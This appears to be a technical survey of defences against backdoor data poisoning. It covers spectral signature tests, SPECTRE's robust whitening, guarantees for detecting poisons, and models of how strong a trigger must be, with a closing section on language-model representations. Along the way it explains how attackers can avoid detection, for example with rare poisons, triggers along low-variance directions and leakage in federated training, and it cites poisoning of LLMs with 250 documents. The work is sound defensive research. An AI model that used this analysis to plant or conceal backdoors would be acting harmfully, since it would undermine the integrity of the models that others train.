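| Deer with small pixel changes | 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |
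| Deer altered by an image generator | 250 | 246 | 239 | 250 |
| Deer altered by an image generator | 125 | 79 | 124 | 125 |

Over all 18 attacks, the average share of poisons removed was 41% without whitening, 70% with ordinary whitening and 99% with robust whitening. Robust whitening was never worse than the alternatives. The difference was largest in the pixel and wave attacks with 125 poisons, where ordinary whitening removed at most 67 and robust whitening at least 123.

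Ordinary whitening leaves PCA with nothing to find, but it still helped, probably because the quantum-entropy score does not rely on a single direction. When every direction has the same variance, the score has no meaningful direction to favour and behaves roughly like squared length. Ordinary whitening also keeps the few directions in which deer images vary most from dominating that length. The poisons can then stand out, up to the limit set by masking. They stand out more if they vary more widely than the clean images, a possibility the shrinkage formula leaves out.

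Ordinary whitening did slightly worse than no whitening in two attacks: the two wave patterns with 500 poisons and the generator-altered deer with 250. In both, detection without whitening already caught more than 90% of the poisons, so the poisons' raw variance was a useful signal, and ordinary whitening removed it.

Robust whitening accounts for only part of SPECTRE's advantage over the 2018 test. On those two attacks, the 2018 test removed 176 of 500 poisons and 47 of 250. Scoring unwhitened representations along several directions instead of one raised these numbers to 457 and 246.

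Ordinary whitening matched robust whitening exactly in all three attacks that used the smaller pixel change, and with 500 generator-altered deer. A small poison share weakens masking, which may have helped when there were only 125 poisons. But it can't be the whole explanation, because with the same share, ordinary whitening caught all the deer with the smaller pixel change and fewer than a third of the three-pixel poisons.

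### Finding the direction after ordinary whitening

Because ordinary whitening is reversible, a defender might keep it and look for the poisons with something other than variance. Brubaker and Vempala take this approach in isotropic PCA. They illustrate it with points spread evenly along two parallel line segments, whose lengths are chosen so that the variance is the same in every direction and PCA can't single one out. But if every point is scaled to distance one from the origin, the variance becomes largest in the direction that separates the segments.

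For two Gaussian groups, the algorithm first whitens the data with their ordinary covariance. It then gives each example x a weight of exp(−‖x‖²/(2a)), where a is a large constant, so distant examples count less. When one group is much smaller, its mean lies further from the origin, and its examples lose more weight. The weighted mean therefore moves towards the larger group along the line between the two means, which is Fisher's direction after ordinary whitening. If the groups are equally large, the weighted mean doesn't move, and the algorithm uses the direction in which the weighted data vary most.

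The guarantee is weak for small groups because the required separation grows with 1/w², where w is the smaller group's share. At w = 0.05, the means would have to lie 800 standard deviations apart, not counting a constant and a logarithmic factor.

The method may work at much smaller separations, but the number of examples still limits it. With Gaussian groups, M = 6 and 250 poisons among 5,000 examples, the sampling error of the weighted mean is roughly a fifth of its movement in 20 dimensions and roughly equal to its movement in 100 dimensions. In the 100-dimensional case, the estimated direction would be about 45 degrees off in the whitened data and would separate the groups by about 3 clean standard deviations instead of 6.

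Invariant coordinate selection (ICS) is another approach. The defender standardises the data with one estimate of their spread, applies a different estimate to the result, and looks for the directions in which the two estimates differ most (*Refining Invariant Coordinate Selection via Local Projection Pursuit*, 2021). According to *Numerical considerations and a new implementation for ICS* (2022), the method can find Fisher's discriminant without labels in mixtures of elliptical distributions, a family that includes the Gaussian.

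Whitening with a robust covariance and then applying PCA is a special case of ICS in which the two estimates are the robust covariance and the ordinary covariance. Archimbaud and colleagues recommend a pair that needs no robust estimate: the ordinary covariance and a matrix of fourth moments in which each example is weighted by its squared Mahalanobis distance. This pair requires outliers to make up less than about 21% of the examples, the same condition as for kurtosis.

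They tested ICS on simulated sets of 1,000 examples, of which 20 were outliers. The table shows the percentage of outliers found, averaged over five kinds of outlier.

| Method | 6 dimensions | 25 dimensions | 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Mahalanobis distance | 94.1 | 72.8 | 52.0 |
| ICS, ordinary covariance and fourth moments | 96.7 | 91.4 | 76.3 |
| ICS, MCD and ordinary covariance | 97.4 | 93.4 | 76.7 |

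The version with MCD found slightly more outliers but also flagged more normal examples, so Archimbaud and colleagues preferred the simpler pair. A defender therefore doesn't always need a robust covariance, as long as the method uses information that the ordinary covariance leaves out. SPECTRE's estimator uses the same kind of information, because its filter also examines fourth moments.

These simulations were easier than backdoor detection because only 2% of the examples were outliers, the clean data were Gaussian, and there were at most 50 dimensions. The fourth-moment signal weakens as dimensions are added. For a shift with M = 6 at a poison share of 5%, the eigenvalue of Fisher's direction falls from 2.5 in two dimensions to 1.06 in 100, while the eigenvalue of every other direction is 1.

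Hayase and colleagues blamed heavy tails for SPECTRE's failures at large k. The same tails could cause errors in ICS too. They raise the fourth moments along a direction even when there are no poisons, so ICS could rank that direction first.

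## A guarantee stated in Mahalanobis distance

The CIFAR-10 experiments show that robust whitening can reveal poisons that the raw test misses, but they leave open how large M must be. Wang and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for SPECTRE and call it the first theoretical justification of defences based on robust covariance estimation. They work in federated learning, where each client sends the server an averaged representation and the server tries to discard the malicious clients. The theorem also covers an ordinary training set, with examples in place of clients. (The journal version of the paper is Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2023), *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training*.)

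### What the theorem assumes and promises

The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The clean representations in the target class are Gaussian with covariance Σ, and the poisoned ones are Gaussian with covariance Σₚ. Each example is poisoned with probability ε.
- After whitening with Σ, the poisons have variance at most ξ in every direction, where ξ is less than 1. The poisons therefore vary less than the clean examples.
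- The poison share is below some constant, and the number of examples n is at least of order d²/ε³, times logarithmic factors.

Choose any positive whole number m. If

M ≥ c_m √(log(1/ε) + ξ),

then with probability at least 9/10, the poison share among the examples that pass the filter is at most c′_m ε^m. The constants c_m and c′_m depend only on m, and the paper does not give their values.

A larger m means a cleaner data set and requires a larger separation, but only by a constant factor. At a poison share of 5%, ε³ is 0.0125%, which is less than one example in 5,000. The poison variance ξ has little effect on the condition as written, because at a 5% share log(1/ε) is about 3 and ξ is at most 1, so the square root lies between 1.7 and 2.0.

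The assumption about ξ excludes some of the attacks on which SPECTRE did best. If an attacker splits the poisons into three equal sub-groups, each 6 clean standard deviations from the clean mean in perpendicular whitened directions, the poisons have a variance of at least 12 in two directions because the sub-groups lie far apart. M is only 3.5, because the average of the three shifts is shorter than each shift. Real sub-groups overlap more, but the attack with 500 poisons and a single trigger also seems to violate the assumption, because its whitened poisons varied widely in many directions.

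The theorem's filter is also simpler than the one in the experiments. It scores each example by its squared projection onto the top singular vector of the whitened data. This is a limiting case of SPECTRE's quantum-entropy score, which uses many directions. The proof also omits the initial projection onto k directions. Including that step would roughly replace d with k and M with M_k, the separation that remains after the projection.

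### How the proof works

The proof first shows that the top singular vector of the whitened data is roughly aligned with the mean shift. The second step is to count the poisons that still go undetected.

Let Δ′ be the mean shift after whitening with the robust covariance estimate. If the estimate is accurate, the length of Δ′ is close to M. The whole class then has covariance

(1−ε)I + ε(1−ε)Δ′Δ′ᵀ + E,

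where the matrix E collects everything that could turn the top singular vector away from Δ′: the error of the robust estimate, the variance of the poisons around their own mean, and sampling error. The robust estimate has a relative error of order ε log(1/ε), and the poisons' variance contributes at most about εξ. With enough examples, E therefore changes the variance in any direction by at most a constant times ε(log(1/ε) + ξ).

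Intuitively, the error is ε log(1/ε) because a filter can't safely remove poisons that look like ordinary extreme examples. The most extreme share ε of a Gaussian sample lies at least about √(2 log(1/ε)) standard deviations from the mean, and poisons at that distance change the variance by about ε log(1/ε). Poisons much further out would be too unusual for a Gaussian sample, so the filter can remove them before they distort the estimate.

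Without E, the top singular vector would lie exactly along Δ′, and its eigenvalue would exceed the others by ε(1−ε)‖Δ′‖². The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far a small change to a matrix can rotate its eigenvectors. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a version that requires a gap between the eigenvalues of the original matrix only. For the top eigenvector, as *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) writes it, the angle θ of the rotation satisfies

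sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / (gap between the two largest eigenvalues),

where ‖E‖ is the largest change that E makes to the variance in any direction. Substituting the two sizes gives

sin θ ≤ C (log(1/ε) + ξ) / M²

for some constant C. (Wang and colleagues reach the same bound by a slightly longer route.) The poison share has cancelled outside the logarithm, because the error and the signal are both proportional to ε. If M² is a large enough multiple of log(1/ε) + ξ, the top singular vector preserves at least half of the separation.

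The last step uses Gaussian tails. The filter removes 1.5 times as many examples as there are poisons, so at least a third of the examples it removes are clean. This keeps the threshold low. With 250 poisons among 5,000 examples, a filter that catches every poison also removes 125 clean examples, which puts the threshold about 2.2 standard deviations from the clean mean. In general, the threshold is at most of order √log(1/ε). A poison survives only if it falls short of this threshold, and the chance of that is a Gaussian tail probability:

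Q((v·Δ′ − c√log(1/ε)) / √ξ).

Here v is the top singular vector, c is a constant, and Q(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds x. Q(x) shrinks so fast as x grows that increasing M by a constant factor turns a bound of order ε² into one of order ε³ or any higher power. The printed lemma multiplies the surviving share by the number of examples, which would make the bound useless for large samples. This is an error, because the proof gives the bound without that factor.

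The argument also shows roughly how large the constants need to be. Suppose that the defender knows Σ, the clean mean and the direction of the shift exactly. For poison shares up to about a quarter, the threshold is at most √(2 log(1/ε)), and a standard bound on the Gaussian tail shows that a remaining poison share of at most ε^m is guaranteed, up to sampling variation, if

M ≥ √(2 log(1/ε)) × (1 + √((m−1)ξ)).

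At a poison share of 5%, with poisons that vary as much as the clean examples (ξ = 1), this requires an M of 4.9 for m = 2 and 5.9 for m = 3. If the poisons have a quarter of the clean variance, an M of 4.2 is enough for m = 3. The true constants in the theorem must be larger, because the defender has to estimate everything.

### What whitening gains and what Gaussian tails gain

Tran and colleagues' 2018 lemma requires ‖Δ‖ to be at least of order σ/√ε, where σ² bounds the variance in every direction. Theorem 1 requires M to be at least of order √log(1/ε). When the poison share ε falls from 5% to 0.05%, 1/√ε grows tenfold, while √log(1/ε) grows by only about 60%.

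Comparing the two formulas overstates the benefit of whitening, because the later theorem also assumes Gaussian data. The factor 1/√ε appears twice in the 2018 proof. Whitening removes one occurrence, and the Gaussian assumption removes the other.

The first 1/√ε comes from alignment. In the raw data, the variance that the shift adds has to exceed a clean variance of up to σ² in some other direction, which requires a shift of order σ/√ε. After accurate whitening, the clean variance is the same in every direction, so the added variance has to exceed only the errors in E, which are proportional to ε. Gaussian tails don't help with alignment in the raw data, because the top singular vector depends only on variances.

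The second 1/√ε comes from separation. The 2018 proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which allows a share ε of the clean examples to lie as far as 1/√ε standard deviations from their mean. In a Gaussian distribution, the cutoff for the same share is only about √(2 log(1/ε)) standard deviations. Whitening doesn't change the shape of the tails, so it can't provide this improvement.

The two-dimensional example shows the size of the two effects. The clean standard deviations are 10 and 1, and the poisons have the same covariance as the clean examples but are shifted along the narrow axis. The table gives the shift that guarantees a remaining poison share of order ε² when the defender has unlimited data. In the last two columns, the defender also knows the clean mean and covariance. The clean standard deviation along the shift is 1, so each number is the value of both ‖Δ‖ and M.

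| Poison share | Raw data, any tails | Whitened data, only the variance bounded | Whitened data, Gaussian tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46 | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| 1% | 100 | 20 | 6.1 |
| 0.1% | 315 | 63 | 7.4 |

Whitening removes the penalty for an elongated cloud, which reduces the required shift by a factor of about five at every poison share. The reduction would be larger for a more elongated cloud and would disappear for a round one, where whitening only changes the scale. Assuming Gaussian tails improves the dependence on the poison share. It reduces the required shift by less than a factor of two at a poison share of 5% but by more than a factor of eight at 0.1%.

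If the defender knows only that the clean variance is bounded, no method can avoid the 1/√ε in the middle column. A distribution with variance one can have 5% of its examples, such as photographs of deer in snow, at a single point 4.4 standard deviations from the mean. If an attacker places an equal number of poisons at that point, the defender cannot use the representations to tell the clean examples from the poisoned ones. At a poison share of 0.1%, this can happen 32 standard deviations from the mean.

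Research on clustering finds the same rate. For k equally large clusters with bounded covariances, *Clustering Mixtures of Bounded Covariance Distributions Under Optimal Separation* (2023) gives a fast algorithm that requires means of order √k standard deviations apart, and describes this dependence on k as the best possible. Each cluster contains a 1/k share of the data, so √k is again one divided by the square root of the share.

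Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, give a robust estimate of the mean. If the data have variance at most σ² in every direction, its error is of order √ε·σ, which is optimal up to a constant. If the data have covariance I and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the error falls to order ε√log(1/ε). A share ε of poisons at distance s moves the mean by about εs, so dividing each error by ε gives the distance beyond which poisons move the mean by more than the error bound. These distances scale as σ/√ε and √log(1/ε), the same two rates as in the detection theorems.

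The two gains are harder to separate in practice than in the table because the defender has to estimate Σ. The guarantee for SPECTRE's covariance estimate also assumes Gaussian data. If clean data can include a few very distant examples, the defender can't tell whether such examples should count toward the clean covariance. The heavy tails that Hayase and colleagues suspected in low-variance directions could both distort SPECTRE's whitening and place clean images among the poisons.

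### How many examples the guarantee needs

Theorem 1 needs on the order of d²/ε³ examples. For 100 directions and 5% poison, this is 80 million, before constants and logarithmic factors. By the same count, 5,000 examples would not be enough even for one direction. The robust covariance estimate accounts for a factor of d²/ε², which Diakonikolas and colleagues describe as optimal up to logarithmic factors. The remaining factor of 1/ε probably arises because the proof also needs an accurate sample mean and covariance for the poisoned examples, which are only a fraction ε of the data.

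Whitening therefore requires more data. Robust estimation of the mean takes on the order of d/ε² examples if the covariance is known, and d²/ε² if it must be estimated too.

The requirement is sufficient, but the estimator may do well with fewer examples. On synthetic data with hundreds of dimensions, Diakonikolas and colleagues measured errors almost indistinguishable from sampling noise. They had to tune the filter's thresholds by experiment, because a direct implementation of their original algorithm removed no outliers in many realistic cases. SPECTRE's results on CIFAR-10 therefore depend on an estimator that performs better than its guarantee and uses settings that the theory doesn't supply.

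A sharper limit is the BBP threshold from the two-dimensional example, which applies even when the defender knows the clean covariance exactly. It reflects the large variance that some direction has by chance in a finite sample. With k dimensions and n examples, pure noise with a true variance of one in every direction has a largest sample variance of about

(1 + √(k/n))².

For n = 5,000, this is 1.3 when k is 100 and 3.6 when k is 4,096.

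Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2004), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, determined when a real signal stands out from this noise. If all but a few of the true eigenvalues equal 1, the largest sample eigenvalue separates from the rest only if one of the true eigenvalues exceeds 1 + √(k/n). They proved this for Gaussian data with complex entries and conjectured that real-valued data have the same threshold. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, proved it for real-valued data too, assuming finite fourth moments rather than a Gaussian distribution. In one of their simulations, the entries were random signs, k was 1,000, n was 2,000 and the largest true eigenvalue was 4. The largest sample eigenvalue was 4.67, as the theory predicted.

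For a whitened class whose poisons have the same covariance as its clean examples, this is the earlier condition

ε(1−ε)M² > √(k/n).

With 5,000 examples and 5% poison, going from 4,096 dimensions to 100 lowers the M required from about 4.4 to about 1.7.

Crossing the threshold does not make the direction accurate straight away. Johnstone and Yang (2018), in *Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked covariance models*, give a formula for the angle θ between the sample direction and the true one in the limit of large k and n. Writing s for ε(1−ε)M² and γ for k/n,

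cos²θ = (1 − γ/s²) / (1 + γ/s)

above the threshold, and zero below it. Their model allows the large component to have a non-Gaussian distribution, so it fits a class made up of a clean group and a poisoned one. The next table uses the formula to calculate the separation that remains along the sample direction, M cos θ, for new examples from the same distribution.

| M | Separation with k = 100 | Separation with k = 4,096 |
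|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 6 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 6.8 |

In 100 dimensions, the sample size hardly matters once M is 4. The main difficulty is then the overlap between the groups, and separating them requires an M of about 5 or 6. In 4,096 dimensions, PCA would not reveal the poisons at M = 4.

Finite samples have no exact threshold, but Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, shows that the top direction can still abruptly stop aligning with the signal. When the largest eigenvalue due to noise exceeds the one due to the signal, PCA returns a random noise direction. A defender near the threshold could therefore succeed on one data set and fail completely on another with the same M.

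For a fixed number of examples, the threshold also brings back the old dependence on the poison share. Solving for M gives

M > (k/n)^(1/4) / √(ε(1−ε)),

which grows as 1/√ε. When the poison share falls from 5% to 1%, the required M rises from 1.7 to 3.8 in 100 dimensions and from 4.4 to 9.6 in 4,096 dimensions. Theorem 1 avoids this growth by assuming more examples as the poison share falls. *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) notes that the threshold disappears when the number of dimensions becomes negligible compared with the number of examples. At the sample size of the theorem, k/n is at most of order ε³/d, so the threshold lies far below √log(1/ε). An attacker who uses very few poisons may therefore evade a defender with 5,000 examples at a separation that the theorem, with its much larger sample, would call sufficient.

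### Filtering over thousands of rounds

The theorem guarantees that the remaining poison share is small, but it may not be small enough if the model keeps training. Wang and colleagues tested SPECTRE and several other defences on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, in a federated system that selected 50 clients in each round. With 3% of the clients malicious, every defence they compared with their own slowed the backdoor, but the attack's success rate still approached 100% within 12,000 rounds, an effect they call backdoor leakage. SPECTRE delayed this the longest.

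This can happen because malicious updates keep arriving. Over 12,000 rounds, the server receives 600,000 client updates, of which 18,000 are malicious. A filter that caught 99% of these would still let 180 through, each from a client that held ten poisoned images. In an ordinary training set, the defender filters once, and the poisons that remain may be too few to install a backdoor. Here, the model accumulates what it learns from each malicious update that gets through.

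The leak took fewer rounds when a larger share of clients was malicious. With 15% of clients malicious and 1,200 rounds of training on EMNIST, the attack succeeded 99% of the time against SPECTRE applied to the clients' representations. With the same share on CIFAR-10, it succeeded 76% of the time.

As a second defence, Wang and colleagues train another model from scratch on the filtered updates and stop early, before it has learned the backdoor. The system consults this model whenever the main one predicts the target class. For a simplified two-layer network and clustered data, they prove that early stopping gives correct predictions if the poison share is at most 1/(4(L−1)), where L is the number of classes. With ten classes, this is about 2.8%. The filter therefore only has to bring the poison share down to this limit, and Theorem 1 gives conditions under which it does. At a malicious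 share of 15%, the combined defence cut the attack's success rate to 0.7% on EMNIST and 1.4% on CIFAR-10.

The experiments do not test the theorem directly, because they use far fewer vectors than it requires. The filter had 50 vectors per round and reduced each one to 32 numbers. At a malicious share of 15%, the theorem would require some 300,000 vectors of that length, again before constants and logarithmic factors. SPECTRE may have leaked because of the small share that the theorem allows, or because 50 vectors are too few to estimate a covariance matrix with 528 distinct entries.

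Averaging helps the defender. In the version of EMNIST with similar clients, each client averages about ten images of the target class, and all of a malicious client's images of that class are poisoned. The average of ten independent images has a tenth of the variance of a single image but the same mean shift, so M is about three times as large between clients as between images. Averages are also closer to Gaussian than individual representations are, so they come closer to satisfying the theorem's first assumption.

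## How much separation a working backdoor needs: a 2026 Gaussian model

SPECTRE's guarantee gives a value of M at which a defender can remove nearly all the poisons. An attacker could stay below that value if a backdoor still works there. In September 2026, Seddik and Seddik calculated how strong a trigger must be for a backdoor to work, using a classifier simple enough to solve exactly. Combining their formulas with the spectral condition shows how visible a working attack has to be.

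### A trigger in Gaussian data

The inputs come from two equally common classes, a source class with mean μ and a target class with mean −μ. Both are Gaussian with covariance Σ. The attacker takes a share π of the source class, adds αv to each example and relabels it as the target class. Here v is a direction of length one and α is the trigger's Euclidean length. Two Mahalanobis lengths determine the results:

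S = √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ)  and  A = αT, where T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

S measures how far apart the classes are. The best classifier for clean data is correct with probability Φ(S), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. At S = 1.5, this is 93%. A is the size of the trigger after whitening. The main results assume that the trigger is at right angles to the class difference after whitening, so a clean model would ignore it.

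π is a share of the source class, so it differs slightly from the poison share of the target class, ε = π/(1+π). When π is 5%, ε is 4.8%.

The classifier is a single quadratic neuron,

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c,

which assigns x to the source class when f(x) is positive. Seddik and Seddik fit it by least squares to an unlimited amount of poisoned data. In the version with fixed features, β is zero and the classifier is linear. In the version with learned features, u is Σ⁻¹v/T, which is Fisher's direction for the trigger, and training sets w, β and c.

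They chose u by hand, but a real network would have to learn it. As a check, they also trained u by gradient descent, with S = 1.5 and π = 10%. The learned direction had 95% of the largest possible overlap with the trigger at A = 4, and 64% at A = 16.

### Why the trigger can be weaker when features are learned

When the features are fixed and few training examples are poisoned, training gives the trigger's direction a weight proportional to πA. The trigger moves an input a distance A along that direction, so it changes the output by an amount proportional to πA².

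With learned features, the weight β is proportional to πA², and the squared feature (u·x)² is about A² for a triggered input. The trigger therefore changes the output by an amount proportional to πA⁴. In the limit of rare poisons and strong triggers, the attack's success rates are:

- fixed features: Φ(−S + ((1+2S²)/S) × πA²/(2+πA²))
- learned features: Φ(−S + ((1+2S²)/S) × πA⁴/(4+πA⁴))

Both rates start at the ordinary error rate, Φ(−S), and rise towards the same upper limit, Φ(S + 1/S). At S = 1.5, they rise from 6.7% towards 98.5%. Clean accuracy changes only by order π², so the defender gets almost no warning from it.

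To keep the same success rate with fewer poisons, the attacker must hold πA² constant if the features are fixed and πA⁴ constant if they are learned. The required A therefore scales as π^(−1/2) with fixed features and π^(−1/4) with learned ones. With a hundredth as many poisons, the trigger must be ten times as strong for fixed features and about three times as strong for learned ones.

The power of −1/4 is accurate only for very rare poisons. At S = 1.5 and a success rate of 90%, the limiting formula gives A = 4.0 at π = 5% and A = 6.0 at π = 1%, while the exact solution gives 6.4 and 7.7. The gap narrows as A grows because the variation in the squared feature between triggered inputs matters less.

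Seddik and Seddik present their result as a theoretical counterpart to an experiment on language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents could install a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). The larger models trained on more data, so the poisoned share of the training text fell from 0.0035% to 0.00016%.

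The π^(−1/4) law does not by itself explain a constant number of documents. If the trigger's strength stays the same, constant success requires a constant share, so the number of poisoned documents must grow with the data set. A 22-fold fall in the share would require a trigger about 2.2 times as strong, but Souly and colleagues did not strengthen the trigger for larger models, so another factor must be involved. They point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, an effect that the quadratic neuron leaves out.

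### Tests on synthetic data and images

Seddik and Seddik tested the two laws on synthetic data and on three pairs of image classes: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. For shares π between 1% and 36%, they searched for the smallest α that gave a success rate of 60% or 90%. On a logarithmic plot of α against π, the slopes were about −1/2 with fixed features and −1/4 with learned ones on all four data sets. In a separate test with a neural network, a weaker trigger was also enough when the network's features could change during training.

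The table gives some of their results at π = 1%.

| Data | Success at α = 1, fixed | Success at α = 1, learned | Success at α = 5, fixed | Success at α = 5, learned | Clean accuracy, fixed | Clean accuracy, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 8% | 8% | 33% | 70% | 93% | 93% |
| MNIST | 15% | 97% | 59% | 100% | 85% | 97% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7% | 95% | 25% | 99% | 94% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 53% | 42% | 99% | 66% | 71% |

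In the image experiments, Seddik and Seddik estimated the means and covariance of each pair of classes, then trained the quadratic neuron on 10,000 points drawn from a Gaussian mixture with those values, not on the images. They describe this as relaxing the Gaussian assumption, so the experiments appear to be a stronger test than they are.

The clean accuracies are also hard to reconcile with the theory. On a mixture of two equally common Gaussian classes with the same covariance, no classifier can beat the best linear one. Yet on MNIST the model with learned features was 12 percentage points more accurate than the linear model. The two models must have differed in some way other than their response to the trigger.

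The MNIST success rates raise the same doubt. Both models faced the same trigger, so T should be the same for both, but the limiting formulas give different values. A 59% success rate at α = 5 with fixed features implies T between about 2.4 and 2.8, while 97% at α = 1 with learned features requires T of at least 7. The experiments support the claim that learned features help the attacker but do not confirm the formulas' exact values on image data.

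### The cheapest direction for a trigger

Seddik and Seddik write that a trigger along a direction of large within-class variance is cheaper for the attacker. This rests on the error about Mahalanobis length noted earlier, and their own formula implies the opposite. Along an eigenvector of Σ with variance λ, the trigger's length must be

α = A/T = A√λ.

In the two-dimensional example, where the variances are 100 and 1, an attack that requires A = 7.7 needs a trigger of length 77 along the wide axis but only 7.7 along the narrow one. The mistake also affected the experiments. To simulate a stealthy attacker, Seddik and Seddik put the trigger along the direction of greatest variance, where their theory requires the longest trigger.

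Two other analyses agree with the corrected reading. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) study linear classifiers in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, with the number of input dimensions comparable to the number of examples. They prove that, for squared loss, a trigger of fixed length that is unrelated to the class difference has the most effect along the direction in which the data vary least. They then trained an 18-layer image network on two CIFAR-10 classes, using triggers of equal length along different eigenvectors of the images' covariance. The attack again worked best along directions of low variance.

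*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) reaches the same conclusion for Gaussian data and a fixed share of poisons. It also proves that if the data do not vary in some direction, an arbitrarily short trigger along that direction is enough for the backdoor to work. Such a trigger has infinite Mahalanobis length. The paper's simulation is less conclusive because the direction of least variance was also perpendicular to the class difference, and either property could have made the trigger effective.

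An attacker with a limit on the trigger's length therefore does best along a narrow axis, where the raw spectral test is weakest and whitening helps most. At π = 1%, the trigger of length 7.7 adds only about 0.6 to the variance along that axis. Whitening can't reveal a short shift along the wide axis, but in this model such a shift is also too weak to install a backdoor.

### How visible a working attack is

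The poisons have mean μ + αv and the clean target class has mean −μ, so the mean shift is Δ = 2μ + αv. When the trigger and the class difference are at right angles after whitening,

M² = 4S² + A².

After whitening with the clean covariance, the poisons add

ε(1−ε)M² = π(4S² + A²)/(1+π)²

to the variance along the shift. Call this amount the whitened signal. The table gives its value for attacks that succeed 90% of the time at S = 1.5, with A calculated from the exact solutions.

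| π | A, fixed | M, fixed | Whitened signal, fixed | A, learned | M, learned | Whitened signal, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.2 | 11.6 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 25 | 25 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 8.3 | 0.67 |
| 0.1% | 79 | 79 | 6.3 | 11.6 | 11.9 | 0.14 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 251 | 6.3 | 19.4 | 19.6 | 0.04 |

With fixed features, attack success and the whitened signal depend on the same product, πA², apart from the small contribution of the class difference. The attacker can't reduce the signal by using fewer poisons, because keeping the same attack success would then require a stronger trigger.

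With learned features, the attack's success depends on πA⁴, while the signal still depends mainly on πA². As π falls, the signal from a working attack shrinks roughly as √π, even though M grows. Because M grows, the separation condition in Theorem 1 becomes easier to meet, provided the defender has the large sample the theorem requires.

With a limited sample, the signal must also exceed the BBP threshold, √(k/n) for k dimensions and n examples. With 5,000 examples and π = 1%, the signal of 0.67 would be easy to detect in 100 dimensions but would fall below the threshold in 4,096.

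The number of poisons matters more here than their share. For rare poisons, the square of the signal is about π × πA⁴, and a given success rate fixes πA⁴, so the signal exceeds the threshold when nπ, roughly the number of poisons in the class, is greater than k/(πA⁴). For a 90% success rate at S = 1.5, that takes about 8 poisons in 100 dimensions and 326 in 4,096. Adding clean data lowers the poison share and the signal, but it also lowers the chance variation. These counts are optimistic for the defender because they assume exact knowledge of the clean covariance.

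So far the trigger has had the same strength in training and at test time. Flynn and colleagues vary the two strengths separately, since a physical trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign, may be limited in size at test time. With the test trigger fixed, strengthening the training trigger first increased the attack's success and then reduced it. Very strong triggers make the poisons so easy to classify that the model can fit them with little weight on the trigger.

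The same peak appears in the linear model of Seddik and Seddik. For small π, the weight on the trigger is proportional to A/(1 + πA²/2), which is largest when πA² = 2. When the whitened signal exceeds about 2, strengthening the training trigger weakens the backdoor's response to a fixed test trigger and makes the poisons easier to find.

### The class difference in mislabelled poisons

The term 4S² in M² comes from the distance between the classes, not from the trigger. The poisons are source-class examples with the target label, so they would lie 2S from the clean target mean even without a trigger. This distance is 3 at S = 1.5 and 6 at S = 3, where a clean classifier makes about one error in 740. When the classes are this far apart, a defender may find the poisons mainly because they are mislabeled. Correctly labeled poisons would lack this part of the separation.

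The class difference in the inputs may not carry over to a network's representations. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, trained a deep image network on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned. The poisoned examples were indistinguishable from clean examples of their original class in the raw images, but in the representations just before the output layer, the trigger had moved them towards the mean of the target class. Granziol connects this with neural collapse, the tendency of last-layer representations with the same label to gather around a single mean late in training. As the poisons move closer to that mean, the class difference contributes a smaller part of Δ.

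### From inputs to representations

Seddik and Seddik's Gaussian model describes inputs, while the spectral tests examine representations. The difference matters most when the trained model learns features, because the shrinking signal in the table is in the inputs.

Suppose that the defender could examine the learned feature itself, q = (u·x)²/2. For clean examples of the target class, q has variance 1/2. The mean of q is higher for the poisons by A²/2, so the squared Mahalanobis separation along q alone is

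(A²/2)² / (1/2) = A⁴/2.

For small π, the whitened signal in q is therefore about πA⁴/2. Substituting this into the success formula for learned features gives the formula for fixed features, with πA⁴/2 in place of πA². So in the limit of rare poisons, an attack that succeeds 90% of the time at S = 1.5 leaves a signal of about 6.3 whether the features are fixed or learned, provided the defender examines the feature that the classifier uses. If the defender examines the inputs instead, the signal shrinks with the poison share.

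Applying this result to a real network is harder because the network has many features and the defender doesn't know which one responds to the trigger. The network's representations may not be Gaussian, and the layer the defender examines may not preserve the trigger's feature. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) also covers attacks that manipulate the representations so that poisons lie close to clean examples, which makes the poisons much harder to detect.

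## Language and code models: raw directions, whitening and clean reference data

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a representation for each token at every layer. These representations often vary far more in some directions than in others, so raw variance should be a poor guide to poisons and whitening should be more useful. Papers from 2025 and 2026 test parts of this expectation, but most try only one of the two measures.

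### A few very large activations

*Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) reports that a few activations in language models have variances orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The effect differs between models. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, measured how many principal components account for 50% to 95% of the variance at each layer. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few components accounted for even 95%. This was not true of BERT, Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2. The largest activation in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B was about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

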